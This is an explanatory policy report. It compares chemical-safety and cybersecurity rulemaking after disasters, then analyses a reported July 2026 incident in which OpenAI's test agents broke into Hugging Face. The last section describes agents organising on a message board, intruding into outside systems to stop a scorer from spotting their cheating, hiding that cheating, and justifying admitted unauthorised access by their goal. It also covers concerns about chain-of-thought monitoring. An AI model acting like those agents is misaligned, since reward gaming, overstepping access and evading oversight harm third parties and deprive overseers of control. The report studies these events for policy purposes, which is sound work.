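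The EPA's earlier figures also give industry some support. In 2017 the agency estimated that its amendments would cost about $131 million a year, and that accidents at regulated plants caused about $275 million a year in measurable damage. On those figures alone, the amendments would have had to prevent nearly half of the damage to pay for themselves.

People who favour the rule can answer that ten years of ordinary accidents say little about the worst ones. A $10 billion disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year would add $200 million to the average annual damage, yet about 82% of ten-year periods would pass without one. If the EPA had included that risk, its amendments would have needed to prevent about 28% of the damage instead of 48%. This result depends heavily on the assumed 2%, which nobody can measure well.

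Campaigners also point to the number of people at risk, which *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, puts at more than 175 million Americans. That figure counts the people an accident could reach and doesn't measure how likely an accident is. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. The rise makes it harder to argue that the existing rules are enough, but it doesn't show that the missing provisions would have prevented those accidents.

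### A security programme that expired

The Department of Homeland Security began regulating security at dangerous chemical plants in 2007. The programme was a response to the threat of terrorism after 11 September 2001, not to a chemical accident. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. These sites had to meet 18 standards, accept inspections and check staff for links to terrorism. The business in West held enough ammonium nitrate that it had to report to the programme, but it had never done so.

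Congress had given the programme an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Axios (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The programme's legal authority ended days later, and Congress has not restored it.

In this case industry wanted to keep the rules. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, supports bringing the programme back, according to 3E, a chemical safety consultancy. Companies cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist themselves. When the programme ended, it was checking about 500,000 people against the list. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year. The agency that ran the programme now offers voluntary help, but the staff available for its chemical plant work fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025.

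This law had an expiry date, so its supporters needed Congress to renew it in time. One senator could block the renewal without persuading anyone that the programme was a bad idea, whereas opponents of most laws need a majority to repeal them.

### The Chemical Safety Board

President Trump has asked Congress six times to end funding for the Chemical Safety Board. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that a president cannot close the Board alone because Congress created it by statute. Congress has refused each request so far, and in January 2026 large majorities in both chambers passed a spending bill that gave the Board $14 million.

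The White House budget office says the Board is redundant because the EPA and OSHA already have the necessary powers, and it considers the Board's independence from the president unconstitutional (Sherwood 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). The Board's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. The EPA and OSHA do look into accidents, but mainly to find out whether somebody broke their rules. Because the Board doesn't write the rules, it is also freer to conclude that they were inadequate.

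On 26 May 2026, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. A House spending bill drafted before the disaster would have cut the Board's funding to $8 million, according to Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee. Eight days after the rupture, the committee restored the full $14 million. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, proposed the change, which had support from both parties according to the public broadcaster OPB (2026).

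The Longview disaster probably helped the Board in the House, although in January Congress had also rejected a deep House cut without a disaster of this size to prompt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) notes that both chambers passed stopgap bills in the summer to continue existing funding into December. The Board remains weak. By June only two of its five seats were filled because the president had not nominated anyone for the other three, and he can leave them empty without Congress's agreement.

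### Which measures lasted?

| Measure | Legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso Directive, 1982 | European law | Replaced by stricter versions |
| Disclosure of stored chemicals, 1986 | US statute | In force |
| Chemical Safety Board, 1990 | US statute, with yearly funding | Open but short of members |
| Risk management plans, 1996 | EPA rule that Congress required | In force |
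| Safer technology duties, 2017 and 2024 | EPA rules that Congress allowed but did not specifically require | Repealed once; second version under threat |
| Plant security programme, 2007 | US statute with an expiry date | Expired in 2023 |

The statutes without an expiry date lasted, and so did the duties they spelled out. The basic risk management rule has survived for 30 years, even though it is only an agency rule. A new administration can change its details, but the EPA can't stop requiring risk management plans unless Congress changes the law. The law didn't specifically require the safer technology duties. Like the offshore drilling rule that followed Deepwater Horizon, they depended on how regulators chose to use their general powers.

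Public disclosure has also been cut back at times. In 2006 the EPA let more companies file a shorter report on their toxic releases, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. In 2025 the agency took down a website, opened a year earlier, where people could look up risk management information. Companies still had to report the information, but it became harder to find. The EPA amended the rules on reporting stored chemicals again in June 2026, mainly to match OSHA's definitions.

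A statute can also last for decades without having much effect. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, called for plans for worst-case spills of oil and other hazardous substances. The EPA issued its rule on the other substances only in 2024, after campaigners sued. Carter (2026) reports in *EPA Spill Rule* that in October 2026 the agency moved the deadline for plans covering these other substances from June 2027 to June 2030. If the new date holds, companies won't have to comply until almost 40 years after Congress passed the law.

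Six measures are too few to show that a measure's legal form determines whether it lasts. The disclosure duties were also cheaper than the safer technology duties, so companies had less reason to fight them. Broad support makes a law easier to pass and to keep, and Congress passed its two main chemical safety laws with support from both parties. The EPA wrote the later rules when the parties disagreed more sharply about regulation.

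These cases give good reason to expect that a costly duty an agency adopts on its own authority will be at risk when the presidency changes hands. They are much weaker evidence that the safer technology duties would have survived as a statute. Congress might never have passed one, and trying to pass one could have used up the time the EPA had to act.

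## What have major cyberattacks done to cybersecurity rules?

Cyberattacks are a closer comparison for AI incidents than chemical explosions are, because they often go unnoticed. When spies copy a file, the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice for months and may never learn what the spies did with the copy. Investigators can disagree about how the intruders got in and whom they worked for. The hacked company is the victim of a crime, but its carelessness may also have harmed its customers, so people argue over whether the government should help it or punish it. Companies and intelligence agencies also keep many details secret, sometimes with good reason, because publishing a weakness helps the next attacker. An AI incident can have all these features, and some events, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, are both AI incidents and cyberattacks.

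### Waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

For three decades, officials and business leaders have expected a "cyber Pearl Harbor", cybersecurity's version of a warning shot. *Stop waiting for a “cyber Pearl Harbor”* (Rivero, 2022) describes it as a single disastrous hack that would finally make the world take the threat seriously. The name refers to the 1941 Japanese attack that brought the United States into the Second World War.

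Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, gave the best-known warning in New York in October 2012. According to the transcript in Lawfare's *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*, he said attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water and shut down the power grid. A real attack had taken place two months earlier, when a virus called Shamoon made more than 30,000 computers useless at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

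In his speech, Panetta asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which would have set security standards for critical infrastructure such as power plants and pipelines. Its sponsors had already made the standards voluntary to win support. The bill needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate. It got 52 in August, before the speech, and 51 a month after it.

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the analogy in its title from 1991 to the Russian interference in the 2016 US election. For those 25 years it kept nearly the same meaning, a catastrophic attack on infrastructure that causes physical damage. Government officials did the most to spread the idea, and journalists repeated it uncritically, although the warnings were often vague about who might attack and contained little evidence.

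*Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019) argues that the Pearl Harbor analogy hid the real threats. The Russian operation in 2016 relied on stolen emails and fake social media accounts, and it destroyed no infrastructure. This argument is plausible, but the researchers studied how people talked about threats, not how agencies used their staff and money, so the study can't show that the analogy made anyone miss the Russian operation.

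People have since applied the label "cyber Pearl Harbor" to events that look nothing like Panetta's scenario. Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*, mention China's theft of US government personnel records, disclosed in 2015, and a lawyer's false claim that foreign countries had rigged voting machines in the 2020 election. They worry that such exaggeration distorts the choice of response. The comparison can also make serious damage look minor because nobody died. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, described the records theft as espionage, not an attack. That was accurate, but it doesn't settle how well an organisation should have to protect its records.

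An opinion piece in Security Magazine suggests that the public might never hear of a cyber Pearl Harbor, because private companies own most critical infrastructure and prefer to keep incidents quiet. This is quite possible for theft or spying, but hard to believe of an attack that blacks out a city. A concealed attack would fail one of Birkland's tests for a focusing event, which is that the public and officials learn of it at the same time.

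### SolarWinds and the reporting law

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had entered its network through an update to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer systems. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into Orion's maker, SolarWinds, and hidden malicious code in the update. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies used the code to get into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies without disrupting their systems. Within a week of the news, Lawson and Valeriano observed that nobody knew the extent of the damage, mainly because the cybersecurity field had no way to measure it.

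The attack did expose a specific gap in the rules. No general law required FireEye to tell the government about the breach, and the spying might have continued if the company hadn't voluntarily gone public. According to PubKGroup's *The SolarWinds Cyber-Attack*, Congress had spent years considering whether to require companies to report attacks, while businesses called the requirement unnecessary and feared lawsuits. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts set up by Congress, had recommended a reporting law in March 2020, nine months before the attack became known.

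Even with a proposal ready, the law took another 15 months. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2021 after senators disagreed about which businesses it should cover. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and officials feared attacks on American infrastructure. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to SolarWinds, the Colonial Pipeline attack and the war. Because these came so close together, nobody can tell whether SolarWinds alone would have been enough to get the law passed.

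Under the law, companies that run critical infrastructure must report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. But Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which companies and incidents the law covers, and the duty starts only when CISA's rule takes effect. The agency's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule that matched the reporting they already did for other regulators.

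CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and asked for more comments in February 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A funding lapse then delayed its meetings with companies (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). Covington noted that the final rule's scope could still differ materially (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Almost six years after the SolarWinds attack became public, the law had not yet required any company to report anything.

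The wait delays better reports, which CISA says help it connect attacks that would otherwise look separate. Some victims of the SolarWinds operation had noticed odd activity months before FireEye did, but they didn't recognise it as part of something larger.

### Did the government adopt 80% of the commission's proposals?

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, newsletter writer gabsherm uses the reporting law to argue that AI safety advocates should prepare for a crisis, and says the government implemented roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations over the following five years. That figure is too high if "implemented" means finished.

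The commission's successor project scores the commission's 82 original recommendations every year. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) reports that in 2024, 48% were implemented and another 32% were "nearing implementation". A recommendation can count as nearing implementation if the government has carried out part of it, or if a bill containing it has a clear path to approval. In 2025, the number fully implemented fell from 39 to 29, or 35% of the total. The combined share of recommendations implemented or nearing implementation fell from 80% to about 70%.

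For example, the Biden administration re-established a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats, and the Trump administration announced its closure in August 2025. Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so the people who produced the scores had a stake in its plans, but that would give them little reason to exaggerate a decline.

The SolarWinds hack doesn't explain all the successes either. The largest group of recommendations, including a new national cyber director, became law through the defence bill for 2021. Congress almost always passes this annual bill, and both chambers had passed the 2021 version by 11 December 2020, two days before the public learned of the hack. The commission had spent months working on the bill with members of Congress, some of whom sat on the commission.

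### Colonial Pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline attack led to binding security requirements much faster. The pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, the company found that DarkSide, a criminal group believed to operate from Russia, had locked some of its business computers and was demanding a ransom. Colonial shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million. The hackers had got in with a leaked password for an old account that required no second proof of identity.

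The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. In 2014 its pipeline branch had one full-time employee. Three weeks after the attack, TSA ordered the operators of the most important pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and check their defences for gaps. In July it also ordered specific protective measures.

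TSA could move quickly because it already had the legal power to issue urgent directives without a vote in Congress or public comment. Few parts of cybersecurity have such a clear authority. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, which covers both Colonial and SolarWinds, describes responsibilities spread across many agencies and private industries. The public also felt the attack directly through the petrol queues, although most of the disruption came from the company's decision to shut the pipeline and from panic buying.

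Issuing the directives quickly caused problems. Operators complained that some measures suited office computers better than pipeline equipment, and in 2022 TSA rewrote them to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. The directives also expire after a year unless TSA renews them. TSA proposed a permanent rule only in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

### Equifax

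Equifax keeps credit records on most American adults, most of whom never chose to deal with it. In September 2017 it announced that hackers had stolen personal data on more than 140 million people, including Social Security numbers. The hackers had used a known software flaw for which a fix had been available for months, but Equifax had not installed it. Richard Smith, who had just resigned as chief executive, told Congress that one employee had not passed on the instruction to install it.

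Congress held hearings but has still not passed a general privacy law. A 2022 bill came closest, passing a House committee by 53 votes to 2. It then stalled, partly because California politicians did not want it to preempt their state's stronger law. Supporters and opponents of earlier bills had also fought over whether individuals should be able to sue companies.

Congress did change the law in two smaller ways. Less than seven weeks after the announcement, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a federal rule that would have let customers of financial companies join class-action lawsuits. Republicans had opposed the rule before the breach, so the breach didn't cause the vote, but it didn't prevent the vote either. In May 2018 Congress passed a law meant mainly to loosen the rules for banks. It also gave everyone the right to freeze their credit records for free, which makes it harder for thieves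 to borrow in their names.

The harm from the Equifax breach was hard to see. In February 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and officials said they had found no sign that anyone had used the data. If the thieves wanted it for intelligence work, most victims would never notice. A general privacy law was also an imperfect answer, because such laws mostly govern what companies may collect and share, and Equifax had failed at basic maintenance. New York addressed that problem more directly in 2018 by extending its cybersecurity rules for banks to credit-reporting companies.

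### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, Americans learned that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of several large telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate* says the intrusion affected at least eight American communications companies. US officials said the intrusion allowed China to locate millions of people and record phone calls. The hackers also reached systems that phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

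Those systems exist because of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires phone companies to build networks that the police can tap with a court's permission. On 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the law also required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025), the FCC suggested that a company could break the law by failing to adopt certain security practices. The FCC also proposed a rule requiring communications companies to write cybersecurity plans and certify every year that they were following them.

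An inquiry into what had gone wrong was already under way. After SolarWinds, Biden had ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private experts would investigate major incidents, much as investigators examine air crashes. He told the board to start with SolarWinds, but it never published a review of that attack. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists the board's reviews of a flaw in widely used software, a hacking gang called Lapsus$, and Chinese hackers' 2023 theft of emails from Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the theft and needed to change its attitude to security.

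On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. According to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025), the department wanted to end the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security. Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, objected that the board was still investigating the most damaging breach of the US phone system in recent memory. SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire* reports that former members could reapply, but that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, feared the decision would delay the inquiry. In May, Senator Warner's office (2025) published a letter in which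 senators urged the department to re-form the board.

The department dismissed all its committees at once, so there is no good reason to think it was trying to protect the phone companies. The board also had weaknesses, since it could not force anyone to give evidence and some of its members worked for technology companies. But Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* is right that the decision derailed the investigation, and with it the chance of an independent public account of how the phone companies had let the hackers in.

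In November 2025 the FCC, now under the Republican Brendan Carr, voted 2 to 1 to withdraw both the January ruling and the proposed rule. The FCC (2025) said in its official notice that the ruling had misread CALEA and that the proposed requirements would be ineffective. In a draft of the order, it also called the January ruling vague and objected that the previous leadership had settled the question without public comment. The FCC preferred what it called an "agile and collaborative approach". Phone companies had agreed to fix known flaws faster, tighten access to their systems, search for intruders and share more information. Their trade groups welcomed the vote and argued in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that the January ruling had made it harder to keep networks safe.

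The legal objection has some merit. Congress wrote CALEA to make wiretaps possible, and the section the FCC relied on is mainly about who may switch them on, so reading it as a duty to secure a whole network was a stretch. The complaint about public comment is less convincing, because the FCC also withdrew the proposed rule, which would have let it collect comments. The agency could instead have looked for a firmer legal basis and proposed a narrower rule.

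Cole (2025) reports in *FCC Rescinds Contested Biden-Era Cybersecurity Ruling* that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, thought the vote gutted the agency's response to Salt Typhoon. Two days before the vote, Senator Maria Cantwell had argued in a letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), that such sophisticated foreign attackers called for stronger protection, "not rolling back existing protections". The FCC replied, in effect, that the companies had already shown stronger defences during months of talks. The companies may well have improved, but their commitments were voluntary, unlike the rescinded duty, which had been binding for ten months. Outsiders also had no finished inquiry to compare the commitments with.

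### When the attacker is foreign

When a foreign government is behind an attack, officials can act against it instead of regulating the company that failed to keep it out. After SolarWinds, Senator Richard Durbin called the hack "virtually a declaration of war", and the Biden administration later imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten diplomats. After Salt Typhoon, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, and the new Trump administration declared that the United States must go on the offensive against Chinese hackers, as Ma and Montgomery recount. In 2025 the FCC tightened its limits on Chinese equipment and testing laboratories while dropping the new duty on American phone companies. In Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025), Carr describes the intrusion as the latest in decades of attacks by foreign adversaries. On that view, American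 phone companies are mainly partners in the country's defence.

The government needs companies' help because much of the evidence is on their computers. In December 2015, six months after officials disclosed the theft of government personnel records, Congress passed a law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about threats. Panetta had asked for such protection in 2012. The law may well have improved security, but it didn't require companies to protect anything.

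But the hackers were foreign in all four cases, so their nationality can't explain the different results. The Colonial Pipeline attack still led to security duties. After SolarWinds, fear of Russia helped Congress pass the reporting law, although industry accepts a duty to report more easily than a duty to be secure. Biden's order of May 2021 was a clearer exception, since it led federal agencies to require their software suppliers to confirm that they followed secure practices. That duty applied only to companies selling to the government, and in June 2025 Trump cancelled a plan to make them submit proof.

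Equifax fits this explanation least well. Legis1 includes the breach among its examples when describing a report on foreign cyber threats, but nobody publicly charged China with it for more than two years. People mostly blamed the company, and Congress still passed no privacy law. Congress also didn't pass one after an American hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019. A regulator fined the bank $80 million under existing rules.

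A foreign threat doesn't guarantee stronger defences. Ma and Montgomery report that in 2025 the White House proposed cutting nearly 17% of the budget and about a third of the workforce of CISA, an agency that helps defend American networks.

An agency's existing powers seem to explain what happened to the rules better than the attacker's identity does. TSA had clear authority over pipelines, while the FCC relied on a disputed reading of a wiretapping law. The attacker's identity probably matters more in the argument over blame. If a foreign state steals an AI company's model and uses it in an attack, the company can present itself as a victim and ask for the government's protection. That would be much harder if the company's own AI agent had broken into someone else's network during a test.

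## How did rival groups explain the 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had to explain a break-in at Hugging Face. It had been testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and some of them got into Hugging Face's systems. Within weeks people were using the attack to argue for slowing AI development, making OpenAI pay, protecting freely downloadable models, or changing nothing. Two theories from political science help explain how people could draw such different lessons from one event.

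### Framing contests

After a crisis, politicians and interest groups compete to define how severe it was, what caused it, who is to blame and what should follow. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) call this a framing contest.

*Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by the same researchers, compares 15 crises and describes three basic positions. Some people treat the event as an unfortunate incident that calls for no change. Others see a serious threat and defend the existing policy. A third group sees an opportunity to expose what is wrong with that policy and replace it. The result depends partly on whether critics demand a new approach or settle for adjustments, and whether defenders resist all change or concede a limited reform.

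People can agree that an event was serious and still change very little. The 2008 chapter rates the results of 14 crises, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the loss of two space shuttles. Seven led to policy reform, and the other seven led to policy fine-tuning or no change. The researchers warn that the cases are not a systematic sample, so the even split is weak evidence about crises in general.

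Boin and colleagues also observe that inquiries into unexpected crises almost always find earlier warnings. The blame then falls on leaders if they heard the warnings and did nothing, or on people lower in the hierarchy if the leaders never heard them. Something similar happened at OpenAI.

### Coalitions and Swedish nuclear power

The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, puts more weight on what people sincerely believe. It sorts beliefs into three layers. The deepest layer holds general values, such as how far to trust markets. The middle layer holds positions on a whole policy field, such as whether a government should be able to stop an AI project. The top layer holds details, such as how many days a company has to report an incident. People revise details fairly easily but seldom change the deeper beliefs.

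On this theory, a shock makes a major policy change possible, but the change happens only if the shock weakens the dominant coalition, brings its rivals to power or changes some minds.

Daniel Nohrstedt, a Swedish political scientist, tested the framework on Sweden's nuclear policy after two foreign accidents. Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, Sweden's Social Democrats supported nuclear power and opposed a referendum on it. About a week after the accident, they agreed to hold one. All three options on the 1980 ballot called for eventually phasing out nuclear power, and parliament then set 2010 as the deadline.

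The party reversed its position within a week without having concluded that nuclear power was unsafe. Nohrstedt's *External Shocks and Policy Change* (2005) explains the reversal mainly by party strategy. An election was due that September, nuclear power divided the party's supporters, and a referendum took the issue out of the campaign.

Chernobyl did far more harm to Sweden, where fallout contaminated food and grazing land, but it changed policy less. In 1988 parliament decided to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped those dates in 1991. Nohrstedt studied this response in *The Politics of Crisis Policymaking* (2008). Sweden already had a phase-out date by 1986, which probably made it easier for the government to respond without changing its basic policy.

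The phase-out did not last. Sweden closed the first two reactors under the policy in 1999 and 2005, but in 2010 parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones. *Sweden's nuclear energy landscape*, from the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, describes the government's more recent policy as a "bold reversal" of the phase-out.

Markard et al. (2015) found that the coalitions in Swiss energy policy stayed largely the same after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but opinions within them became more varied. By 2013, a majority of the organisations and officials involved supported a move to a different energy system. Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017. A shock may therefore weaken agreement within a coalition for years before the law changes, and a study of only the first two years would miss that change.

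Framing research predicts that groups will use the attack to promote policies that suit them, but it doesn't predict who will win. The coalition framework predicts that most groups will fit the attack to beliefs they already hold. The Swedish case suggests that a party might also change its policy for electoral reasons without changing its beliefs.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

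On these figures, 7% of the agents attacked Hugging Face, but 58% of those on the message board did. That doesn't prove the board persuaded them. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had done unusually large amounts of reasoning, so the board may have attracted agents that were already more persistent than the rest.

The attack's main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

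Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, later examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and corrected this account. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to keep the automatic scorer from detecting this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check for such answers, so the effort was pointless.

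The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still checking whether the intruder had accessed customers' data. The agents also got into systems belonging to users of at least two other services.

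Some agents recognised that they might be breaking the rules. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as justification. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

### Five readings of the attack

| Reading | Cause | Culprit | Proposed policy |
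|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Capable agents pursued a goal in ways that nobody intended | AI developers generally, and the race between them | Slow or pause development; independent tests and monitoring |
| Security failure | Weak isolation and missed warnings | OpenAI | Better practice; liability for damage |
| Defenders need open models | Commercial safeguards hampered the investigation | Companies and officials that imposed the safeguards | No broad limits on open models; shared security tools |
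| Exaggeration or hoax | Marketing, or software following its prompt and training | OpenAI's publicity and credulous listeners | None |
| Race with China | AI is advancing everywhere | Nobody in particular | Keep developing AI while adding safeguards |

People can hold several of these readings at once. For example, a company can lose control of its agents because its security is poor. The readings are also about different things, since the argument about open models concerns the defence against the attack and the one about China concerns the drawbacks of a remedy.

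For five days, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a criminal or a foreign government as the attacker. If OpenAI had never identified its own agents, the public debate might have resembled the one after SolarWinds, with the AI industry seen as the victim.

### Loss of control

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, told the senators that recent incidents with agents "are our warning shots". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had used the same term soon after the attack and urged the government to act.

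The Center argued that computer security could take years to catch up with AI, so more models would probably escape unless developers deliberately slowed down. Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and training methods that let people keep inspecting how models reason.

Much of the evidence supports these speakers. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, they tried to hide their cheating, and the company did not notice the break-in for about a week. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. Two leading companies had lost control of agents in the same way, which makes it harder to dismiss the attack as one company's mistake.

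The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and asked them to hack software. It gave them a lot of computing time and set problems that might have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An ordinary customer's agent would face stronger safeguards and probably an easier task. The agents' goal was narrow. However, some began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group, which is closer to what people worried about loss of control have predicted.

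It is less clear which rule would have helped. The agents escaped during the kind of test companies use to find out whether a model is dangerous, and the model that led the attack was not for sale. A law that only required testing before release would not have prevented the attack, and might have required the test. A useful rule would have to cover how companies contain and monitor models inside their laboratories. A pause could have prevented the attack if it had begun before OpenAI trained the model, but opponents could reply that better containment would have done the same with much less disruption.

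OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It promised stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, much more monitoring, and slower capabilities progress when safety required it. It had already locked away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and delayed its most advanced training runs. The company agreed with its critics that the event was serious, but its remedies were voluntary commitments it could later change.

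According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI's safety policy had promised before the attack to halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. AI safety experts thought the attack showed that a model had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether it agreed.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complains that OpenAI treated the problem as "mostly prosaic". The disagreement matters because much of OpenAI's plan depends on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons. Hobbhahn told the senators that in 2025 researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language that people could not fully understand. Monitoring will become less useful if later models do this more often. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable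 technical solution.

### One company's security failure

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, put most of the blame on OpenAI. He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At the hearing, he compared liability for AI companies to an ordinary rule of American law: "if you break it, you pay for it".

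OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents moving through the company's network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services, and the security team opened an incident.

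OpenAI places the failure fairly low in the company, saying that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Hawley places the failure at the top. Boin and colleagues describe this kind of dispute over who knew. Both accounts could be partly right, because senior managers also decide how warnings reach them.

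If OpenAI had stopped the tests after any of these warnings, it would almost certainly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This is the best evidence that ordinary good practice would have been enough. The aftermath of the July incident suggests otherwise. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents had found new ones and rebuilt their message board. Fixing each fault as it appears may not work against agents that can find the next one within days.

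Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told the senators about an attack that basic precautions had stopped. An AI system had guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was mainly making familiar attacks faster and easier, rather than creating new ones. But the Hugging Face attack used flaws that the company had not known about and that changing passwords would not have fixed.

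People who blame OpenAI disagree about the remedy. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued the company in California on 29 September under the state's computer access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

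Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Liu that existing laws might apply, but that sorting this out in court would be confusing. Criminal law often requires proof that a person intended the act, and no person at OpenAI appears to have intended this one. Ohm suggested making companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

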